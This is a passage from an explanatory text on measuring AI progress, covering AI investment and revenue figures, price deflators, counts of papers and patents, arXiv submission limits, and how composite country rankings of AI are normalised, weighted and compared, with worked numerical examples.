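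Some AI developers rely on cloud services from their own investors. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which has run its models largely on Amazon's cloud. In November 2026 the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank worried that trouble in one area would spread to others.

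The same circularity weakens an index. If the chipmaker in the example buys only $5 billion of shares, the lab may have only $5 billion for computing, and the cloud company may then need only $4 billion of chips. That single decision could cut the sum from $28 billion to $14 billion. Someone who used funding, cloud revenue and chip sales as three indicators would see them fall together and might mistake their agreement for convergent evidence.

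### Revenue

Revenue shows what customers pay, so it is closer to an output than investment is, but it still depends on accounting choices. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualised revenue at $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales in the same way as Anthropic's.

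Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider's cut is 20%, the same sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue or $80 to OpenAI's, and both would comply with American accounting rules. If the provider also reports its $20 as revenue, the sale adds $120 to the industry's total revenue with Anthropic's method and $100 with OpenAI's.

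AI shares fell in response to the correction, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The choice of method could also determine whether a developer is subject to the rules Anthropic has proposed for companies earning more than $500 million from AI.

Companies calculate annualised revenue by taking the sales of a short period, often a month, and multiplying them up to a year, which assumes that sales continue at the same rate. If a company sells $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, its December sales are $2.85 billion, or $34 billion annualised. Its actual sales for the year are $21 billion. "Recurring" revenue should include only subscriptions and other repeat business, but reporters use "recurring" and "annualised" interchangeably. Stanford HAI treats published revenue estimates for AI companies as showing a direction,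 not a precise amount.

Revenue also excludes the value people get from free use. A study that Stanford HAI cites asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. It estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to them in early 2026. The average answer among users was $125 and the median was $11.40, so a small group with very high valuations accounts for most of the total.

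### Adjusting for prices

Because prices change from year to year, statisticians divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to estimate how much the money bought. The OECD does not adjust its venture capital figures for inflation. They show $258.7 billion in 2025, slightly more than in 2021. American consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between those years, so the 2025 total is worth about $217 billion in 2021 dollars, 15% less than the 2021 total.

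Consumer prices are the right deflator for someone who wants to know what investors gave up to fund AI. They don't show how much AI research the money paid for, because its main ingredients, chips and researchers, have prices of their own. If E stands for spending on an ingredient and P for its price relative to a base year, the real amount is

E₁/P₁ + E₂/P₂ + …

Suppose a lab spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on computing, and doubles both amounts the next year. Over that year, researchers' pay doubles and the price of a given amount of computing halves. The lab now has the same number of researchers and four times the computing. At the first year's prices, its budget has grown from $100 million to $250 million, with $50 million for researchers and $200 million for computing. Deflating the second year's $200 million by a 3% rise in consumer prices would give $194 million,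 and would not show that computing quadrupled while the number of researchers stayed the same.

Statistical agencies struggle to measure the price of AI chips because, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, the chips have become more expensive, their performance per dollar changes very quickly, and many buyers have confidential long-term contracts. Counting chips avoids this problem. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were introduced that year. But this equivalence depends on which property of the chips one compares, and a chip count leaves out researchers. To adjust spending on researchers for price changes, R&D statisticians usually use the general price index for the whole economy, which doesn't capture employers bidding up pay in one profession.

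International comparisons raise the same difficulty. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a sum would buy the same goods in two countries. For example, a dollar might trade for 7 yuan on the currency market, while 3.5 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar does in America. A Chinese lab that spends 35 billion yuan on salaries and 35 billion on imported chips would then have a budget of $10 billion at the market rate and $20 billion at PPP. Neither figure is right, because the lab pays local prices for staff and world prices for chips. Converting salaries at PPP and chips at the market rate gives 10 + 5 = $15 billion.

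Comparisons of AI spending sometimes omit currency conversion. The OECD's venture capital brief reports a ratio of 2.4 between the upper estimate of European AI investment in 2023, €294 billion, and that year's worldwide venture capital for AI, $123.6 billion. That figure comes from dividing euros by dollars. At the year's average exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the ratio is 2.6.

### What spending tells a forecaster

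Spending figures are available early. The OECD collected its venture capital data for 2025 on 9 January 2026, whereas the European estimates for 2023 came out in September 2025. Early figures for the latest year tend to be too low, because data firms often add small deals later. Listed companies' annual accounts are also audited, while almost no benchmark scores are, although private labs' revenue often reaches the public through unnamed sources. Spending also has no ceiling, whereas a benchmark can't register any improvement beyond 100%.

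Capital spending is useful for forecasting how much computing companies will have in a year or two. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies were expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026. To estimate how much computing that will buy, a forecaster needs to know what share goes to chips and what the chips will cost. If the share is between 50% and 70% and the price of computing falls by between 20% and 40%, each $100 billion buys computing that would have cost between $62 billion and $117 billion at the old prices. The forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly two, even if the spending figures are exact.

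Whether the spending continues depends partly on revenue. Carpinelli and colleagues found that an AI rack costing $4.5 million could earn between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year in rent, with running costs of about $0.2 million. If customers rent it all the time, it pays for itself in about five to eight months. At half the lower rent, that would take 17 months, or longer if the rack sometimes stood idle. Interest rates and investors' moods also affect investment, so funding may fall for reasons unrelated to the technology.

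Forecasts of capability based on spending must also account for developers getting more from the same resources. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable internal numbers) than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of OLMo's training data. A forecaster who assumed that capability rises in proportion to a model's size or cost would have predicted a large gap in capability between the two.

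## Counting AI papers and patents

Papers and patents are outputs of research, so they reflect what researchers achieve more directly than spending does. They are easy to count because journals and patent offices publish them, but two published totals for the world's AI publications in 2024 differ widely, at about 60,000 and about 258,000. Anyone counting AI papers has to decide what qualifies as one, where to look for them and which country gets the credit.

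### What makes a paper an AI paper

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network". This search misses papers that use other terms and catches papers that mention neural networks only in passing. Another method is to count papers by subject code. Researchers who post preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed yet) on the website arXiv choose a code such as cs.AI, for artificial intelligence within computer science. A paper on speech recognition may carry a different code, and is counted only if the people building the index included that code.

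Stanford HAI's AI Index uses an automated classifier that compares each paper's title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computer science topics. The classifier looks for exact topic names and for words with related meanings. It then drops topics that don't fit and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to, so it can recognise an AI paper that never uses the term "AI".

Any of these methods can produce an accurate total while counting some of the wrong papers. Suppose 1,000 papers include 200 about AI, and a search finds 150 of them plus 50 others. The total of 200 is right, but a quarter of the papers counted are not about AI. If the 50 missing papers come mostly from one country, that country's share will be too low. To find such errors, somebody has to read samples of both the papers the search found and those it rejected.

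### Two counts for 2024

Stanford HAI's figure of 258,000 comes from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and covers English-language papers in computer science. The figure of 60,000 comes from Dimensions, a database owned by the company Digital Science. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises the company's analysis. The figures differ fourfold because the two organisations count different sets of papers as AI papers.

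Digital Science and the AI Index disagree about China's share of the world's citations of AI research. Digital Science puts it above 40%. In the AI Index, whose publication data also end in 2024, it is 20.6%, compared with 12.6% for the United States (The Next Web, 2026). Missing data on authors' institutions could account for much of the gap between the two estimates for China. OpenAlex records institutions for only about half of its AI publications. If half of all citations went to papers with no recorded institution, a country with 20.6% of the total would have 41% of the citations that can be assigned to a country. Anyone who publishes a country's share should therefore state how they treated these papers.

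Counts of AI papers also depend on whether they include preprints. Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 shows 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv. Without the repositories, the total would fall by almost a quarter. Many of these preprints will later appear in journals, so the split for the latest year is provisional, and a database that fails to match the two versions counts the paper twice. The published shares also need checking, because the text beside the chart gives journals' share of AI publications as 62.8%, but 124,000 is 48% of the 258,000 total.

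### Whole and fractional counting

When a paper has authors from several countries, an index builder can give each country a full point (whole counting) or divide one point among the countries (fractional counting). In the example below, country A shares 40 of its papers with country C, and country B shares none.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by domestic authors only | 60 | 90 | 0 | 150 |
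| Papers by authors from A and C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 different papers |
| Whole count | 100 | 90 | 40 | 230 |
| Fractional count | 80 | 90 | 20 | 190 |

Country A leads by 10 papers under whole counting and trails by 10 under fractional counting. Whole counting is suited to measuring how many papers a country had a part in, and fractional counting to measuring how much it contributed. Some index builders divide each paper's point by author instead of by country. If each of the 40 shared papers had four authors from A and one from C, A would get 32 points for them, which would bring its total to 92 and put it back in the lead.

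Whole counts also don't add up to the number of papers. In the example, the world produced 190 papers, but the whole counts sum to 230. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses whole counting for its AI publication data. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that a paper with American and Japanese authors counts once for each country. Its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the site calculates regional and world totals from these country figures. Adding them up counts the American–Japanese paper twice in the world total, and the more researchers collaborate across borders, the faster the total grows.

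The choice of counting method can also favour particular countries. Ellis reports that China is the most frequent partner of American, British and EU researchers in AI, but depends less on collaboration than any of them. Fractional counting therefore reduces China's total by a smaller proportion than it reduces theirs.

### Weighting papers by citations

Index builders often weight papers by citations so that influential papers count for more. But older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A 2022 paper with 30 citations scores 1.5 if the average for its field and year is 20. A 2025 paper with 6 citations scores 2 if the average for its field and year is 3.

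Another approach is to count only the most-cited papers. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) repeats the AI Index's finding that China and the United States account for most of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. A list this short excludes nearly all ordinary work, but five papers can change a country's share by five percentage points. Thresholds also matter when counting software. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten stars, which users give to projects that interest them.

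### What economists learned from patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. The economist Zvi Griliches reviewed research based on patent counts in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), and called them "a mirage of wonderful plenitude and objectivity". He found that research spending accounted for about 90% of the variation in the number of patents between firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a single firm over time. Patent counts were useful for distinguishing large research programmes from small ones, but they were a poor guide to whether a firm's research was speeding up.

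Patent counts can mislead, partly because firms differ in their propensity to patent, the share of their inventions for which they seek patents. Arundel and Kabla (1998), in *What Percentage of Innovations Are Patented?*, surveyed large European firms and found that drug makers applied for patents on 79% of their product innovations and textile firms on 8%. If the two industries made the same number of product innovations, a count of patent applications would make the drug industry look about ten times as inventive.

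The value of patents also varies widely. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that in several sets of inventions and start-up companies, the most valuable tenth brought in between 48% and 93% of the returns. Suppose firm A owns 1,000 patents worth $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Firm B owns 100, of which 99 are worth $10,000 each and one is worth $50 million, so its patents are worth about $51 million, roughly five times as much as firm A's.

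Laws and budgets also affect the counts. Griliches traced a sharp dip in American patents in 1979 to the patent office's lack of money to print them. In China, local governments subsidized patents for many years, which rewarded firms and universities for filing more. In 2021, the national patent office told local governments to phase out the subsidies by 2025. A later fall in Chinese filings could reflect the end of the subsidies, even if researchers were inventing as much as before.

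### AI patent rankings

In a 2024 report, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 54,000 patent families on generative AI from 2014 to 2023. A patent family groups all the applications for one invention, so an invention with applications in five countries counts once. More than 38,000 of the families came from China and about 6,300 from the United States. For AI patents in general, The Next Web gives China's share as 69.7%.

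These figures are good evidence that Chinese organisations file many more AI patents, but much weaker evidence that they invent more. The second-largest owner in WIPO's count was Ping An, an insurance and finance group, with 1,564 patent families, while Google's parent company Alphabet had 443. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022, had apparently filed no patents on its research before early 2023. An AI company can often keep a training method secret instead of patenting it, because competitors can't see the method in the finished product. American courts have also made software harder to patent since the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision of 2014.

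Counting patent families avoids duplicates, but it gives an invention protected only in its owner's home country the same weight as one protected in ten countries. Some economists therefore count only families with applications in at least two countries, since the extra cost suggests that the owner expects the invention to be valuable. Citations from later patents are another sign of value, and weighting by them can change how countries compare. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) credits China with the larger patent output and the United States with the higher-impact patents. Patent offices usually wait 18 months before publishing an application, so counts for the last two years are too low.

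### Leading companies publish less

A publication count is useful for tracking progress only if researchers publish a fairly stable share of what they find, and the companies with the most capable models no longer do. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. Stanford HAI could not estimate the power used to train many of the newest models because their developers disclose too little. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases (Gringras and Salahshoor, *Frontier Lag*, 2026).

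If a company publishes 50 of its 100 discoveries in one year and 30 of its 300 in a later year, its paper count falls by 40% while its research output triples. A country whose best researchers move from universities to such companies will also seem to decline.

### AI helps to write papers

AI tools push the counts up. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by 40% a year over the next two. In those two years, submissions in the cs.AI category grew more than sixfold, while those in other categories roughly doubled (闻乐, 2026). Gault (2026) reports the sixfold growth as applying to all of computer science, which would be a serious error in an index of the wider field.

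Some of this growth is real research, because AI tools speed up parts of the work. But Gault recounts that the volunteer moderators who check submissions also saw more "thin papers of narrow scope", along with dense papers written by AI and "salami papers", which split one study into several articles. Splitting a study into four papers that each cite the earlier ones adds three papers and six citations to the statistics without any new findings. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's.

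On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still rose 4% from September to October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but one month is too short to show whether the limit slowed the growth. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

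The limit also changes what the series measures. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,000 different submitters, and the monthly total can now grow only if more people submit or more of them use their full allowance. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' working hours now determine how much science enters the record each month. Late in 2025, arXiv had already stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Charts of arXiv's monthly totals should mark these dates.

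### Papers that study old models

Governments and doctors also use academic papers to find out what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor investigated how up to date these papers are. They searched OpenAlex for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They used an AI model from DeepSeek to screen the titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other fields. They checked a sample of the model's decisions by hand.

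One study compared the most capable model each paper tested with the most capable model publicly available at the time of the test, measuring the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This was possible for 12,668 papers. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, a little over half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

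The size of the gap depends heavily on when the models were tested, and fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the median was 3.52. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the estimate of 10.45 points could easily be too high. It is much more certain that the typical paper tests an outdated model than how large the gap is.

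Another of their results shows how much such numbers can depend on a single release date. They compared tested models with better models from the same family that came out within 90 days, and found a median difference of 12.63 points. Most of these comparisons were between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the interval is 91 days and the median falls to 8.54 points.

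To check the ECI, Gringras and Salahshoor compared it with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had promised to discuss the disagreement if the correlation fell below 0.80, but it was 0.934 for the 53 models with both scores. This is convergent evidence from a different method, since votes and benchmark tests have little in common. But a correlation across models of very different strength can be high even when the two scales give different results for models of similar strength. Gringras and Salahshoor also repeated the main analysis with Arena ratings and with the Artificial Analysis index, and again found a positive and growing gap. They had planned to test other weightings of the ECI's benchmarks too, but they do not report the results.

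Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A policymaker who reads in 2026 that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be reading about a model from 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell which conclusions would change with a newer model. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Even so, an index that counted papers reporting AI's successes and failures would describe models that users may have already replaced.

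### What publication counts still measure well

Paper counts are still useful for showing which institutions take part in open research, who works with whom and which topics attract attention. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, which is good evidence that AI research in China is not confined to a few centres. Older data are also safer to use, because AI tools could not yet write a passable article. Most of the growth in Stanford HAI's series, which begins in 2013 with about 102,000 papers, came before they could.

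For recent years, counting active authors is better than counting papers, because a researcher who posts ten thin papers still counts as one person. Both counts miss company researchers who publish nothing because their work is secret. Comparisons work best between institutions of the same kind, such as two universities in one country, whose staff have similar reasons to publish and similar access to AI tools. Patent counts have a narrower use. Investors and regulators can use them to see where companies expect to need legal protection, and therefore which markets those companies plan to enter.

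## Normalising, weighting and combining: country rankings of AI

A country can lead the world in AI investment and still publish few papers per person, so a government can't tell from separate counts of money and papers whether its country is ahead. To produce a single ranking, somebody has to put dollars and papers on a common scale, decide how much weight to give each, and choose a formula for combining them. Each choice can change the ranking even when every figure is accurate.

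In the invented example below, D is last on both indicators, but A, B and C can finish in several different orders.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment ($bn) | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Papers per million people | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0 |

### From the framework to the data

The standard guide to these choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes ten steps. The builder defines the concept, selects indicators, fills gaps in the data, studies how the indicators relate to one another, normalises them, weights and combines them, and tests how much the results depend on these choices. The builder then traces the results back to the individual indicators, compares them with other measures and presents them clearly.

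Country indices of AI are formative, so the builder decides what "AI strength" means. That definition determines, for example, whether the index includes inputs such as research spending as well as outputs such as new products.

Gaps in the data are common. Suppose a fifth country, E, has the same investment as B but no figure for papers. The builder could leave E out, give it the four-country average of 75, or give it B's figure of 100. All three can mislead if E's government published no figure because it had little research to report. No statistical test can detect this kind of gap, because the evidence would be in the missing numbers. The OECD handbook favours filling each gap several times with different plausible values, because the spread of the results shows how uncertain E's score is.

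The builder also has to look for indicators that measure nearly the same thing. In an index of how ready businesses were for electronic commerce, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Giving both full weight may count one thing twice, but a firm can use the internet without having a website. The builder can't settle this from the correlation alone and has to decide whether the two indicators represent different parts of the concept.

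### Putting dollars and papers on one scale

Min-max scaling gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

scaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

A z-score measures how far a country is from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

With log scaling, the builder takes the logarithm of each figure before using either formula, so equal ratios become equal distances. In base 10, investments of 100, 10, 5 and 1 become 2, 1, 0.70 and 0. B's investment of 10 then scores 0.50 under min-max scaling, compared with (10 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 0.09, without logs.

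The builder can then combine the scaled values I₁ and I₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, in an arithmetic or a geometric mean:

arithmetic mean = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂

geometric mean = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂.

With weights of one half each, the example gives these results:

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, min-max | 1 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0 | |
| Investment, logs then min-max | 1 | 0.500 | 0.349 | 0 | |
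| Papers, min-max | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | |
| Arithmetic mean, no logs | 0.667 | 0.379 | 0.520 | 0 | A, C, B, D |
| Arithmetic mean, logs | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0 | C, A, B, D |
| Geometric mean, no logs | 0.577 | 0.246 | 0.201 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

Without logs, A's $100 billion is so large that B and C score almost as low as D on investment. Taking logs narrows A's lead in investment, and C's lead in papers is then just enough to put it first. The geometric mean is low when either indicator is very low, so C's investment score of 0.04 drops it to third place.

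Whether to take logs of an indicator has to depend on how it relates to what the index is meant to measure. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index used logs for telephones and electricity because these technologies matter most in the early stages of development. Logs would suit AI investment if a country's first billion dollars pays for its first laboratories and its hundredth billion adds little. If the index is meant to show which countries can train the most capable models, and doing so costs tens of billions, raw dollars may be better.

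Min-max scores also depend on which countries are in the table. If the builder drops D, the lowest investment becomes 5 and the lowest figure for papers becomes 50. A then scores 1 on investment and 0 on papers, and C scores 0 on investment and 1 on papers. Under the arithmetic mean without logs, A's clear lead over C becomes a tie. Under the geometric mean, those zeros make the totals of A and C zero, so B comes first without leading on either indicator. Some builders avoid zeros by scaling from 1 to 100.

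z-scores don't depend so heavily on the two extreme countries, but they can also change the order. With z-scores, logs and an arithmetic mean, A scores 0.524 and C 0.514, so A is back in first place.

### Why a weight is not an importance

Statisticians can weight the goods in gross domestic product by their prices, but papers and data centres have no common price, so the builders of an index have to choose the weights. Some ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, a method the OECD handbook recommends for at most 10 to 12 indicators. Others derive weights from the correlations in the data, or give each country the weights that produce its best score. In the example, that last method would give A and C the maximum score.

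Most builders use equal weights, but weighting equally at every level of an index can give individual indicators very different weights. According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, in 2024 the consultancy Oxford Insights averaged its indicators into ten dimensions, the dimensions into three pillars and the pillars into a total. One of the four dimensions in the government pillar had a single indicator, whether the country had a national AI strategy, so that indicator's weight was 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3% of the total. AI research papers were one of five indicators in one of the three dimensions of another pillar, so their weight was 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/45, or 2.2%, just over a quarter of the weight given to having a strategy.

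Even the weight an indicator really has doesn't show how much it influences the ranking. In 2013 the statisticians Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli proposed measuring an indicator's importance by the share of the variation in the index that it accounts for:

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y),

where y is the index, x is the indicator, V is the variance and E(y | x) is the average index score of countries with the same x. They applied this measure to well-known rankings of countries and universities and found that importance often differed from the stated weights.

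Suppose an index gives equal weights to two uncorrelated indicators, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Countries' scores have a standard deviation of 20 on the first and 5 on the second. The first indicator then accounts for 400/(400 + 25), or 94%, of the variance in the index, and the second for 6%. To make them contribute equally, the builder would have to give the first a weight of 20% and the second 80%.

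Correlation between indicators also affects how much each one contributes to an index's variation. If an index has three equally weighted indicators with the same spread, and two of them are identical while the third is unrelated, the third accounts for only 20% of the variation. A minister who relies on the one-third weight given in the method note would overestimate how much the third indicator matters.

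### The trade-offs inside an index

A weight sets a rate of exchange between indicators. In the invented example, with an arithmetic mean and no logs, another $1 billion of investment raises a country's score by 0.5/99, and another paper per million people raises it by 0.5/150. So $1 billion counts as much as about 1.5 papers per million people. With logs, the rate depends on how much a country already invests. D's second billion counts as much as 22.6 papers per million people, and A's hundredth as much as 0.3.

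The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the builders of composite indices for not stating the trade-offs between components. He called composites "mashup indices" when their builders had little theory or established practice to guide the choice of indicators and weights. In 2012 he worked out the trade-offs in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In the 2010 version, an extra year of life expectancy raised Zimbabwe's score by as much as about 50 cents of extra annual income per person would. In the richest countries, the equivalent was nearly $9,000.

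These values came from combining a geometric mean with an income scale whose floor was just below Zimbabwe's income. Nobody at the United Nations had chosen them. In a geometric mean, the percentage change in each scaled value determines the gain. A rise of 0.01 doubles an income score of 0.01 but adds only 2% to a life-expectancy score of 0.5. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country could move up the index even as its life expectancy fell, if its economy grew slightly.

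A good reason to use the geometric mean is that it gives governments more credit for improving their weakest area, but strong areas can still offset weak ones. An index builder who thinks that no amount of investment should make up for a loss of basic rights needs a different method, such as comparing countries in pairs and counting the indicators on which each scores higher. That method ignores the size of the gaps, so country A's lead over country C on investment would count the same whether A had $6 billion or $100 billion.

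### Five current indices

Five of the best-known indices show how much these choices vary in practice.

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) describe the current method for Stanford's tool in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. They extended the data to 2024 and streamlined the set of indicators. The table gives the size of the previous version, taken from *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition of the Oxford Insights index, and the OECD (2026) documents its own index in a technical paper.

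| Index | Countries | Components | Scaling, weights and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford) | 36 | 42 indicators in 8 pillars | Experts set the weights of indicators and pillars; users can change them |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media, 2024) | 83 | 122 indicators in 3 pillars | Weighted sums at each level; users cannot change the weights |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights, 2025) | 195 | 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and 6 pillars | The 2024 edition used equal weights at every level |
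| AI Preparedness Index (IMF, 2023) | 174 | 28 indicators in 4 dimensions | Normalised indicators; simple average of the dimensions, from 0 to 1 |
| OECD.AI Index (2026) | 38 | 28 indicators in 5 components | Documented scaling and weights; published robustness and sensitivity tests |

The IMF's index is meant to measure how well an economy could adapt to AI, and many of its indicators would suit an index of general development, such as fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and the average tariff rate. The OECD uses indicators specific to AI, which ties its index more closely to AI but limits it to countries that have such data.

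Stanford's 2024 version measured "responsible AI" by counting submissions on the subject to six academic conferences. This measures research about responsible AI, so a country could score well while its companies deployed AI carelessly. Four of the ten indicators in the economy pillar were investment amounts, including mergers, which mostly move money between owners.

Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* lets users replace the default weights with their own. This is a simple way to test a ranking, though users can't test the effect of indicators that Stanford left out. The OECD tests its index itself. *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the index's technical paper from the National Repository of Academic Texts, mentions robustness and sensitivity checks alongside results for 2023 and 2024.

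Changes between editions of an index make trends hard to interpret. Oxford Insights used to ask how ready a government was to use AI in public services. In the latest edition of its index, it asks how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and it uses six pillars instead of three. China rose from 23rd place to 8th between the two editions. The ranks don't show how much of the rise came from changes in China and how much from the new question and indicators.

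China's rank also changed within the edition. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported from the December version that China was 6th. Oxford Insights replaced that version a month later, and China was then 8th. The OECD advises care with year-to-year changes in its own index, because the indicators and data may change. Iida and colleagues say that China's 8th place "likely understates its true capabilities", because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. They cite China's research output, models and chip industry. If that evidence is good enough to overrule the index, readers interested in China would do better to look at the evidence directly.

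### How far the indices disagree

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared countries' scores on seven indices. The average correlation was 0.47 among five of them: the Stanford, Tortoise Media, Oxford Insights and IMF indices, and the OECD's Going Digital indicators, which cover digital technology in general. Adding the other two, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which cover AI governance, lowered the average to 0.33.

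| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

Oxford Insights and the IMF mostly measure institutions and infrastructure, while Stanford and Tortoise Media give more attention to the size of a country's AI research and industry. A low correlation between such formative indices means that "AI readiness" and "AI vibrancy" are not interchangeable terms. It doesn't prove that either index is faulty, since the two may define different things.

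Levy Yeyati also compared only the parts of six indices that deal with innovation and research. Their average correlation was 0.58, and he concludes that the indices disagree even when they are meant to measure similar things. The lowest correlation, 0.02, was between Stanford's research score and the IMF's innovation score. This may simply be because they measure mostly different things. Stanford mostly counts papers, patents and models, while the IMF includes research spending as a share of the economy, bank credit and trade barriers.

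His figures for individual countries are hard to compare because the indices rank different numbers of countries. India's rank ranges from 4th out of 36 in Stanford's index to 65th out of more than 170 in the IMF's, a spread of 61 places, but both ranks are in the upper half. Relative to the number of countries ranked, India's weakest position is in AGILE, where it is 34th out of 40. Estonia is 32nd in both Stanford's and Tortoise Media's indices, which is near the bottom of Stanford's list but in the upper half of Tortoise's. The United States' rank varies by only 4 places.

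The correlations are also limited because the indices come from different years and each pair covers a different set of countries. Including only leading countries tends to lower a correlation because their scores are close together, while one very high scorer, such as the United States, can raise it.

Some indices may partly measure wealth. The IMF's innovation score has a correlation of 0.70 with income per head, compared with 0.01 for Stanford's research score. Income and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 43% of the variation in the IMF's overall scores, 39% in Oxford Insights' and 3% in Stanford's. Rich countries may also be better prepared for AI, which would produce the same pattern. Anyone who uses the IMF index to explain why rich countries gain more from AI should first check how much it explains beyond income.

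Differences of this kind reach the news. In December 2025 the Philippines ranked 49th of 195 countries in Oxford Insights' index. Two months later, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026) reported on another index, in which a think tank tried to predict which economies would gain the most productivity from AI. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a government can be fairly well organised to use AI in a country whose economy will gain little from it.

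A different definition can change which country ranks first. Oxford Insights ranks the United States first, but Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* ranks China first and the United States tenth, because it measures which countries can turn AI into productive capacity and keep control of the infrastructure.

### Totals and amounts per head

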